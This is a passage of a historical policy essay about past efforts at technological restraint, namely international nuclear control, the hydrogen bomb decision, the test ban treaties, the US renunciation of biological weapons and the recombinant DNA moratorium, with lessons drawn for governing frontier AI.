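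### Whether any deal was possible

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe think failure was close to certain by 1946, and that both governments were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin had committed fully to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and would not accept foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building the bomb. The American army had shrunk after the war and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Europe, so generals wanted the bomb to compensate. A spy scandal in February 1946 turned much of the American public against sharing anything.

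Other historians blame both governments or date the failure earlier. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks that the other required. Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) puts more weight on the war years, when Roosevelt sided with Churchill in keeping the bomb an Anglo-American monopoly. On Sherwin's account, the best chance for an agreement, if there was one, had passed before most officials knew the bomb existed.

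The evidence about Stalin is strong for 1946 and weaker for 1944, when his atomic programme was tiny and no atomic bomb had been dropped on a city. He would probably still have refused inspectors. But trying Bohr's approach would have carried very little risk, because Soviet spies were already inside the Manhattan Project and a private talk would have revealed less than Churchill feared.

Scientists also had some influence on American policy, since Oppenheimer wrote much of what became the official position, though Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, whose report the forum post *Linkpost* reviews, argue that prestige, access and good reasoning are not enough and that only decision-makers reliably affect decisions. The scientists lost their influence when Truman chose Baruch as negotiator and Baruch filled his team with friends who knew little about atomic energy. Writing the proposal gave them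 no say in how far the government would go to get it accepted.

### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the monopoly and led American officials to consider what to build next. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses that explosion to fuse light ones, and in principle its power has no upper limit. In October the Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency that ran the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and all eight members present advised against it. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, so technical doubts were only part of their case.

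They disagreed over whether the refusal should depend on other countries. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the United States should never build the weapon, which could become a tool of genocide. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

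This limit was much easier to check than Baruch's. Nobody would have to search Soviet territory, because a large explosion leaves traces that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, as they had within days of the August test. Research could continue in secret, but a country could hardly rely on a new kind of weapon it had not tested.

Three of the five atomic energy commissioners also opposed a crash programme. Lewis Strauss, who favoured one, wrote to Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called renunciation "foolhardy altruism" and argued that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would be intolerable, whatever its exact military use. Acheson, now Secretary of State, respected Oppenheimer but could not see how to persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. The majority was probably right that atomic bombs would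 be an adequate military reply, but this did not address fears about how allies and voters would react if only Moscow had the larger bomb.

On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice on the hydrogen bomb. By their accounts the meeting lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue. The debate had been secret, so the public learned of the decision only after he had made it.

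### What a delay would have cost

The United States tested its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. It yielded about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The date of the first Soviet test depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a device of about 400 kilotons that used some fusion but could not be scaled up to enormous yields. On 22 November 1955 they tested a true two-stage weapon, comparable in principle to the American device.

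If Soviet work had kept to those dates, the United States could have waited about nine months without falling behind on the looser definition, or three years on the stricter one. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, made a similar case in *The Advisors* (1976). He noted that in November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more powerful than the device the Soviets tested the following summer. With a delay, the country would have lost a period of superiority but remained well able to retaliate.

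Truman could not know any of this in 1950, when American intelligence had just failed to predict when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. The hydrogen bomb had no workable design until early 1951. American restraint probably would not have slowed Stalin. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way.

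In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Bush suggested postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test and proposing a ban on such explosions. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test, so even a short delay would have put the offer before his successors, who negotiated over limits on testing in the following years. They might have refused it too, but Sakharov's judgement was about Stalin's government and is weaker evidence about theirs.

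### The six questions

The attempt at international control and the hydrogen bomb decision give different answers to several of the questions.

| Question | International control, 1944–46 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for restraint? | Bohr and project scientists, then a State Department panel | The government's official scientific advisers |
| Did the government think it was ahead? | Yes, by many years | It was unsure after the Soviet test |
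| What did it think the technology was worth? | A counterweight to the Soviet army and a source of diplomatic leverage | Uncertain in war, but intolerable as a Soviet monopoly |
| Could compliance be checked? | Only with access that Stalin refused | Research could stay hidden, but a full test probably could not |
| Who bore the cost? | The Soviets early on, the Americans at the end | The Americans, if the Soviets went ahead |
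| What happened afterwards? | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 | Both countries had the weapon by 1955 |

The United States had about seven atomic bombs at the end of 1946, while one war plan assumed 196. Even Truman did not know then how few bombs he would be giving up, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. By 1959 the nuclear powers had more than 10,000 warheads.

Beliefs about the American lead discouraged restraint in both decisions. In 1946 officials who expected a long monopoly saw little need for a deal. Truman feared losing the lead in 1950 and thought he couldn't risk holding back. If he had believed Bush and Conant's four-year estimate, he would have had a better reason to bargain while the United States still had a monopoly to trade, though he would still have needed Stalin to let inspectors in.

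## Limits on nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It came seventeen years after the Baruch Plan and was the first treaty to restrict how the two superpowers developed nuclear weapons. Many of the American officials who supported it believed that their country was ahead.

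### Fallout

The three countries held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Bravo, an American test in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers expected. Its fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion throws into the air, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and probably contributed to one man's death. A Pentagon analysis found that such a bomb could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

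Fallout contains strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium, so it builds up in the bones and teeth of children who drink contaminated milk. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it, and in 1961 the physician Louise Reiss reported in *Science* that levels had risen in children born during the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests had caused more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer.

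So testing did harm without any war or accident, and parents could see the evidence in their own children. Protests spread around the world. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a group of advisers that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies unless it showed an interest in reducing arms. He asked whether better weapons were worth "moral isolation", according to the record enclosed with *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958).

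### The argument for freezing a lead

President Dwight Eisenhower also heard a military argument for stopping nuclear tests. In October 1957 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, told him that Soviet missile warheads probably had a weakness that more testing would fix. Rabi said that further American tests would produce better weapons, but that the Soviets would catch up in relative terms. Eisenhower replied that he had often said a country that was ahead should agree to stop "in order to freeze our advantage". The exchange appears in *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), printed in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

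A National Security Council working group under the physicist Hans Bethe set out the reasoning in March 1958. It expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all warhead weight classes by the end of the year. But physics limits the explosive power of a warhead of a given weight, and American designers were already close to that limit for heavy warheads. If testing continued indefinitely, both countries would approach the same limits, and the Soviets would improve faster because they had further to go.

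The group still could not agree whether stopping tests would be a net military gain. The Soviets would soon have warheads good enough for most of their needs, while the United States wanted lighter ones for its submarines and for missile defence. At Dulles's April meeting the president's science advisers favoured a halt with inspections, and the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, questioned whether marginal improvements justified five more years of tests.

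This argument for a freeze is strongest when the leader is close to the limit of what the technology can do, because more work then mostly helps the follower. It is much weaker if the leader can keep extending its lead, as a company might if its AI systems automate its research.

### What outsiders could detect

At the end of March 1958, having just finished a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the West to follow. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first agreed with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to let scientists work out whether anyone could check a ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and studied four methods:

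- aircraft and ground stations can collect radioactive debris from the air;
- acoustic sensors can pick up the pressure wave from a distant explosion;
- radio receivers can pick up its electromagnetic pulse;
- seismometers can record the shock it sends through the ground.

The ground traps the debris from an underground test and muffles the other signals, so a distant observer has to rely mostly on the seismic shock, which can resemble an earthquake. The first movement of the ground can help distinguish the two, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But if the shock is small, background noise can hide that first movement.

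The experts proposed a network of about 170 control posts. They concluded that it could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Settling the remaining cases would require visiting the site and perhaps drilling for radioactive samples. The report did not specify who would staff the posts or who could order a visit.

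American confidence in the plan soon fell. In January 1959 the government announced, based on its latest underground tests, that many more earthquakes than expected would look like explosions. Dulles, who had to present this to the Soviets, thought they would see it as a breach of faith. Burr and Montford explain that the estimate was wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists disputed the figures, but the work was so secret that no one found the error for several years. Secrecy had also protected General Groves's twenty-year estimate of the American atomic lead from scrutiny.

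Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, identified a second problem, which was real. He calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In theory this could cut the signal by a factor of 200, so a 100-kiloton test would look like half a kiloton. Inspecting every Soviet event of that size would have taken about 1,715 visits a year, according to the faulty earthquake figures. But a 10-kiloton test would need a spherical cavity about 125 metres across, with a volume of about a million cubic metres, and several officials doubted that anyone could dig one. Eisenhower heard all this in July 1959 and concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

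The United States is still learning to recognise nuclear tests muffled by decoupling. In 2026 it blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to mimic such a test, and it suspects China of conducting them, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

### The moratorium and its collapse

The day after the Geneva experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests that autumn, and the moratorium began as treaty talks opened. It had no inspections or binding text. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he continued to hold off. The Pentagon kept asking to test, and Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the Soviets could cheat by testing underground.

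By mid-1961 President John F. Kennedy was also moving towards resuming tests. A panel of scientists told him that testing wasn't urgent and that the United States would keep some superiority without it. But a crisis over West Berlin was growing, and in early August he told his advisers that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon". World opinion was the main obstacle. The Soviets removed that obstacle by announcing at the end of August that they would test again, and they resumed testing on 1 September.

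Kennedy and Macmillan responded by proposing an atmospheric test ban that would not require inspectors. After the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests, the first on 15 September. "They had spit in our eye three times," he later told his UN ambassador. In October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, and in April 1962 the United States resumed atmospheric testing. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

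Soviet designers had prepared for this. At a meeting in November 1961, recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American official named Scoville said that they had obviously worked vigorously ever since 1958. A test ban stops explosions but not laboratory work, so the side that breaks it first can resume with a full programme of tests.

The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said the Soviet Union resumed testing because the United States was ahead and could not be allowed to keep its advantage, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He had an interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound, and it is a concern for anyone who favors the freeze argument. The better a limit preserves the leader's advantage, the less reason the follower has to observe the limit, unless the follower also gets something it wants.

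### The number of inspections

The negotiators spent most of their effort on how many times a year foreigners could visit suspicious sites in each country. The table gives their positions on a ban that would include underground tests.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |

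The American figure of 20 came from a plan to visit a fifth of the roughly 100 unexplained events expected each year above a certain size. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, a country would run a 20% risk of exposure if it held one secret test and a risk of about 67% if it held five. With three visits instead of 20, the risk for five tests would fall to about 14%. A modest quota could therefore deter a series of tests, but would be unlikely to deter a single one. In practice, inspectors would often miss the evidence, but they could also use intelligence to choose sites.

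The two governments failed to agree on inspections even though, by early 1963, they were only two or three visits apart. Better research had already shown that small Soviet earthquakes were fewer than the Americans had feared, but the governments had not agreed on how an inspection would work. The disagreement over numbers also reflected a deeper one about what inspections were for. Eisenhower had wanted them partly to get "qualified observers" into a closed society, so Khrushchev had some grounds for calling them a cover for spying. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness.

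A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater avoided the dispute over inspections. Kennedy and Macmillan had offered one in August 1962, and they said in a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project that countries could verify it without on-site inspections. The Cuban missile crisis that October made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on a deal. Khrushchev accepted the idea in July 1963, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days.

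Even this limit could not be checked perfectly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, thought the Soviets could hide some small underwater tests and occasional high-altitude tests over the southern hemisphere. They concluded in August that such cheating would have only a minor effect on the military balance. The treaty's scope depended on which tests could be detected, but the governments also weighed what a cheat might gain from tests that went undetected. Anyone designing checks on AI computing will have to make a similar judgement.

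### What the military got

The Chiefs' support was essential, because their opposition would probably have sunk the treaty in the Senate. On 16 July, with talks already under way, they called a ban of this kind "militarily disadvantageous" in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). Four weeks later they backed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* asked for four safeguards:

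1. an "aggressive" and continuing programme of underground tests;
2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
3. the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly;
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. The third safeguard alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993.

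The Chiefs did not believe that the treaty preserved an overall American lead in technology. They thought the Soviets were ahead in very powerful weapons and would stay ahead. They thought the United States was probably ahead in small weapons, but that underground tests would let the Soviets catch up. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, disagreed. He told the West German chancellor that the treaty would leave America with "an atomic technology which the Soviets will never be able to obtain".

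Both agreed that the United States was clearly ahead in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. That ability also depends on the number of weapons and the means to deliver them, and the treaty limited neither. The Chiefs cared little about the huge bombs that the treaty ruled out, and they hoped the treaty would deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing. They accepted it largely because it left them most of what they wanted.

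### Whether the treaty slowed the race

The United States conducted roughly 700 tests between the treaty and its last test in 1992, and the Soviet Union conducted nearly 500 before stopping in 1990. About two-thirds of the two countries' tests came after the treaty. From 1964 to 1970 the United States averaged about 45 tests a year, more than it conducted in any year before 1958. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

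An essay in the New York Review of Books called the treaty a "bonanza for the military". It argued that scientists learned to do underground almost everything they had once done in the air, and perfected multiple-warhead missiles that way. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that the treaty did little to limit the superpower arms race, but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980, so any such effect was on less determined countries.

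The evidence suggests that the treaty mainly moved the two superpowers' testing underground. It ended tests of enormous bombs and prevented some research into how weapons behave in the air and in space, but most development continued. It did improve public health, although some underground tests leaked. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air in 1970, and that the two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other publicly over possible breaches.

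The partial treaty did not necessarily displace a complete one. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections by July 1963, and the Chiefs would have fought a ban on underground tests. But the treaty may have made a complete ban harder to get later, because it removed the fallout that people had protested against and came with a promise of a steady programme for the laboratories. A comprehensive treaty did not open for signature until 1996. The United States, Russia and China still refuse to ratify it (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026), and in late 2025 Washington and Moscow threatened to resume testing. American experts objected that new tests would let other countries catch up, much as Rabi had argued (Losey, *Experts*, 2025).

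### The six questions

| Question | Moratorium, 1958–61 | Treaty, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for restraint? | The Soviet Union, protesters and the president's science advisers | Kennedy and Macmillan, with public support |
| Did the government think it was ahead? | Mostly yes | McNamara did, but the Chiefs saw a mixed picture |
| What did it think the technology was worth? | Further tests promised useful but often marginal gains | Underground tests were worth keeping, and giant bombs mattered less |
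| Could compliance be checked? | Not reliably underground | Well enough from outside |
| Who bore the cost? | Weapons programmes on both sides | Mostly taxpayers, since underground tests cost more |
| What happened afterwards? | The Soviets resumed after almost three years | Atmospheric tests by the signatories ended, and underground tests continued for decades |

Eisenhower and Kennedy also had better access to dissenting advice than Truman had in 1950. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House, where they could challenge the weapons laboratories on technical grounds. Under Kennedy, a new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had both technical expertise and direct access to the president. James Goodby, who worked there on the test ban, writes in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the agency's influence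 depended on a president willing to protect its right to be heard.

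## The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use germs to kill or sicken people or destroy crops. He had no agreement with the Soviet Union and asked it for nothing in return, and the State Department's historians call the decision unilateral. It went further than the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which either side could end by testing a bomb, because Nixon gave up a whole class of weapons and had the stocks destroyed.

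### What the United States had built

The American biological weapons programme began during the Second World War. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson called it very extensive and named Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and Pine Bluff in Arkansas among its main sites. Scientists tested germs on animals and on volunteers. *The September 11th Sourcebooks* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified records, quotes a description of vaccinated soldiers strapped to chairs in Utah while Q fever blew over them. Testers also dropped light bulbs full of simulated germs in the New York subway. By 1969, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, 25 years of effort had finally succeeded.

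The programme was still cheap. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of a meeting in which General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the programme to Nixon. The stocks came to "pounds, not tons", and agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the defence budget. The factory at Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening it would take two to three years.

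### The argument about a cheap weapon

Meselson visited Fort Detrick in 1963, while advising the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He asked why the army made anthrax spores, and his guide said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson says the answer alarmed him because very few countries could afford nuclear weapons, and this benefited the United States. It would lose that advantage if it introduced a strategic weapon that anybody could afford, which he compared to making hydrogen bombs for a dollar apiece.

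Meselson thought the argument was irrefutable and that he only had to get it to President Lyndon Johnson, but the programme was still running when Johnson left office more than five years later. In the meantime, Meselson argued in public that American policy could only encourage other countries to develop biological weapons, as Matthews (1966) reported in *Meselson Says U.S. Policy Spurs Propagation of Biological Weaponry*.

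Accidents then made the subject harder for officials to ignore. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway after the army tested a nerve agent there. In July 1969 a nerve agent leak on Okinawa made American personnel ill and revealed that the United States stored such weapons on the island. Protesters also objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, had already asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow.

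### How the review reached its answer

While officials worked on the review, 29 scientists, lawyers and other specialists met near Harvard in July. Meselson co-chaired the meeting, and Michael Guhin, who handled the subject on the National Security Council staff, attended. Slater (1969) summarised the discussion for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The group thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, and was very interested in a proposal by James Wiggins, a former UN ambassador, that the United States ban them unilaterally but keep the option of answering a biological attack by other means. The policy Nixon adopted was close to Wiggins's proposal.

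In October a National Security Council staff summary likewise concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine, and the weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They were also too slow for retaliation, because a government would first have to notice the attack and then wait for its own germs to make people ill. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, put the delay at perhaps two weeks for incubation and another two to retaliate.

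The weapons could still work. According to a footnote in the main options paper, tests had shown that commanders could control them in some uses. They added little for a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads, but a country with none might value them much more, which was why Meselson did not want to draw attention to them.

The National Security Council met on 18 November for an hour and 43 minutes, compared with the seven minutes Truman spent on the hydrogen bomb decision. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep only defensive research. Wheeler argued that the programme cost little, that being unable to respond in kind would be catastrophic, and that nobody could easily verify what an enemy had. But he also said the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Laird, whose department ran the programme, said that biological warfare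 had no deterrent value and that the country should renounce it.

Nixon agreed. According to his speechwriter William Safire, he explained privately that "if somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em".

The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited future work to defence but allowed any offensive research needed to design defences. It did not settle the policy on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) told Kissinger that the United States would lose nothing important by treating toxins like biological weapons, and Nixon renounced toxin weapons that February.

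### Safety reasons and strategic reasons

Both of the notorious accidents involved chemical weapons, yet Nixon kept the chemical stockpile of about 30,000 tons of agent, apart from plans to dispose of old mustard gas and to move the weapons off Okinawa. Fear of accidents therefore probably didn't decide the matter. Officials thought Soviet chemical forces were stronger than their own and wanted a way to answer a gas attack without using nuclear weapons. The options paper also warned that giving up chemical weapons unilaterally would remove "a major bargaining lever", but made no such argument for keeping biological ones.

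Safety concerns had an effect, and the agencies all agreed to improve controls and safety measures in both programmes. Public anger helped to start the review and made the renunciation politically attractive. In their 2009 study of Nixon's decision, Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan count these pressures among its causes, along with doubts about the weapons' military value. Wampler reports that Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved the renunciation. But the strategic judgement determined which weapon the government gave up.

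Meselson's influence is harder to judge. On the evening of the announcement he telephoned Kissinger, who had known him at Harvard, and asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside government working together. He added that doing the work quietly had made it hard to mobilise objections. But Kissinger had reason to be polite to a friendly critic. The president's own science advisers had also recommended ending the programme that summer, and Laird's department, which owned the weapons, agreed. Meselson had made a good argument years earlier, but it succeeded only when the department no longer wanted the weapons.

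### A treaty with no inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. Kissinger noted in a memo before the November meeting that the draft did not provide for on-site verification, and that nobody in the government wanted to accept it as it stood. Nixon endorsed the treaty's principles and left verification for later.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, or weapons to deliver them. The convention created no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

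Inspection would have been difficult even if Moscow had allowed it. The same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax, and a small laboratory gives off no signal like the shock or fallout from a nuclear test. Inspectors would have had to judge what a legal-looking plant was for, the same problem the Acheson–Lilienthal panel had seen with nuclear plants. The United States accepted the treaty partly because it had already given up the weapons and would lose almost nothing more by signing.

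### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that look after the treaty. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology business but developed biological weapons. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and its scientists worked on plague and anthrax that antibiotics could not treat. The wider Soviet programme produced smallpox as a weapon.

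In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) consulted Meselson, who found the meat explanation plausible for years. He could take a team to the city only after the Soviet Union fell. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant in early April. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* calls it the deadliest confirmed laboratory leak in history.

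Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited an offensive programme and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Outsiders needed an accident, a defector and a change of government to establish a violation that had lasted as long as the treaty.

### Whether restraint invited the cheating

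The Soviet programme began in the 1920s and continued throughout the years when the United States had its own, so an American stockpile had not deterred it. Its expansion in the 1970s owed a lot to Soviet scientists who told their leaders that genetic engineering would make far better weapons. Nixon's decision may have made the expansion more tempting by leaving the Soviets without a competitor, but there is little sign that the decision caused it.

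The lack of checks also left Moscow unable to confirm that the Americans had stopped. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. They can help explain why it continued, but they came too late to explain why Biopreparat began. The FBI may have deliberately raised Soviet suspicions earlier. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that it had used double agents to persuade Moscow that secret American biological work was continuing.

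Because the treaty had no checks, a determined government could cheat on an enormous scale at little risk, and a suspicious government had no way to find out that its suspicions were wrong. The history is therefore evidence of the danger of treaties without checks, but not that restraint itself invites cheating. In 2001 the United States helped keep the treaty without checks by rejecting a proposed inspection protocol, saying that the protocol could not reliably verify compliance and might expose American defensive research and companies' confidential information.

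### What the United States lost

When Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had cheated, the American government did not restart its own biological weapons programme, which is good evidence that it had lost little by renouncing the weapons. It could still threaten nuclear retaliation, and American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. Vaccines, drugs and better intelligence might have done. Neglecting these defences out of misplaced trust in the treaty was more dangerous than giving up the weapons. American doctors stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, while the Soviet military kept the virus as a weapon.

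The six questions get different answers for the weapon that Nixon gave up and the one he kept.

| Question | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for restraint? | Outside scientists, the president's science advisers and the Secretary of Defense | Protesters and some of the same scientists |
| Did the government think it was ahead? | It knew too little about Soviet work to say | No, it thought the Soviets were ahead |
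| What did it think the technology was worth? | Very little beside nuclear weapons | A useful deterrent on the battlefield |
| Could compliance be checked? | No, and it gave them up anyway | Not in 1969 |
| Who bore the cost? | A small army programme | Nobody at first, because the weapons stayed |
| What happened afterwards? | The Soviets expanded in secret, and the United States never restarted | A treaty with inspections opened in 1993, and the United States destroyed its last stocks in 2023 |

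Frontier AI is much closer to the right-hand column. Governments expect it to bring wealth and military power, and a country that fell behind would have no obvious equivalent of the nuclear arsenal that made biological weapons dispensable. The argument that Nixon could safely ignore Soviet cheating therefore doesn't carry over to AI as a whole. The lesson about checks applies even more strongly to AI, because a country could gain much more from a hidden AI programme than the Soviet Union did from Biopreparat. The end of the Cold War made the chemical treaty easier to reach, but even then governments wanted inspectors before they gave up a weapon they valued.

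Meselson's argument might still apply to particular abilities of AI models. A government with a large conventional and nuclear arsenal gains little from a model that can help design a pathogen, and loses a lot if such models become cheap and common. It could restrict that ability at home without waiting for China, for the same reason that the United States stopped making anthrax. Persuading the government to give up automated AI research on those grounds would be much harder, since it would expect to benefit from that research.

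## Pauses in genetic engineering and virus research, 1974 to today

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some genetic engineering experiments that were among the most exciting in their field. Nixon had given up germ weapons that his Defense Department no longer wanted, but these scientists very much wanted to do their experiments, and some of them had invented the methods. Their pause lasted about seven months and led to rules that American laboratories still follow. Forty years later the US government paused research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it has rewritten its rules for that research several times since.

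### The Berg letter

Recombinant DNA is a molecule that combines DNA from different organisms. Scientists usually make it by cutting out a piece of one organism's DNA with enzymes and splicing it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow.

The usual host was *E. coli*, perhaps the best-understood species in the world, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. It also lives in the human gut. If a laboratory worker became infected with *E. coli* carrying a toxin gene or DNA from a cancer virus, nobody could be sure the bacteria wouldn't spread. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. He shelved the experiment after another biologist objected.

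The National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to study the danger. He and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

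They asked only for caution with other animal DNA and acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated any danger. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but by its account everyone complied.

In 1939 Leo Szilard failed to persuade Joliot-Curie even to keep quiet about chain reactions. Berg had an easier task because few laboratories could do the work, no war was coming, and the pause was due to end after a conference the following winter. A biologist who cheated would also have gained little without publishing the result, and publishing would have exposed the cheating. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model it never announces.

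### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 scientists, joined by journalists and a few lawyers, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They mostly discussed how to resume the work safely. One lawyer warned the scientists that anyone injured by an experiment could sue, and this seems to have alarmed them more than some of the biological risks did.

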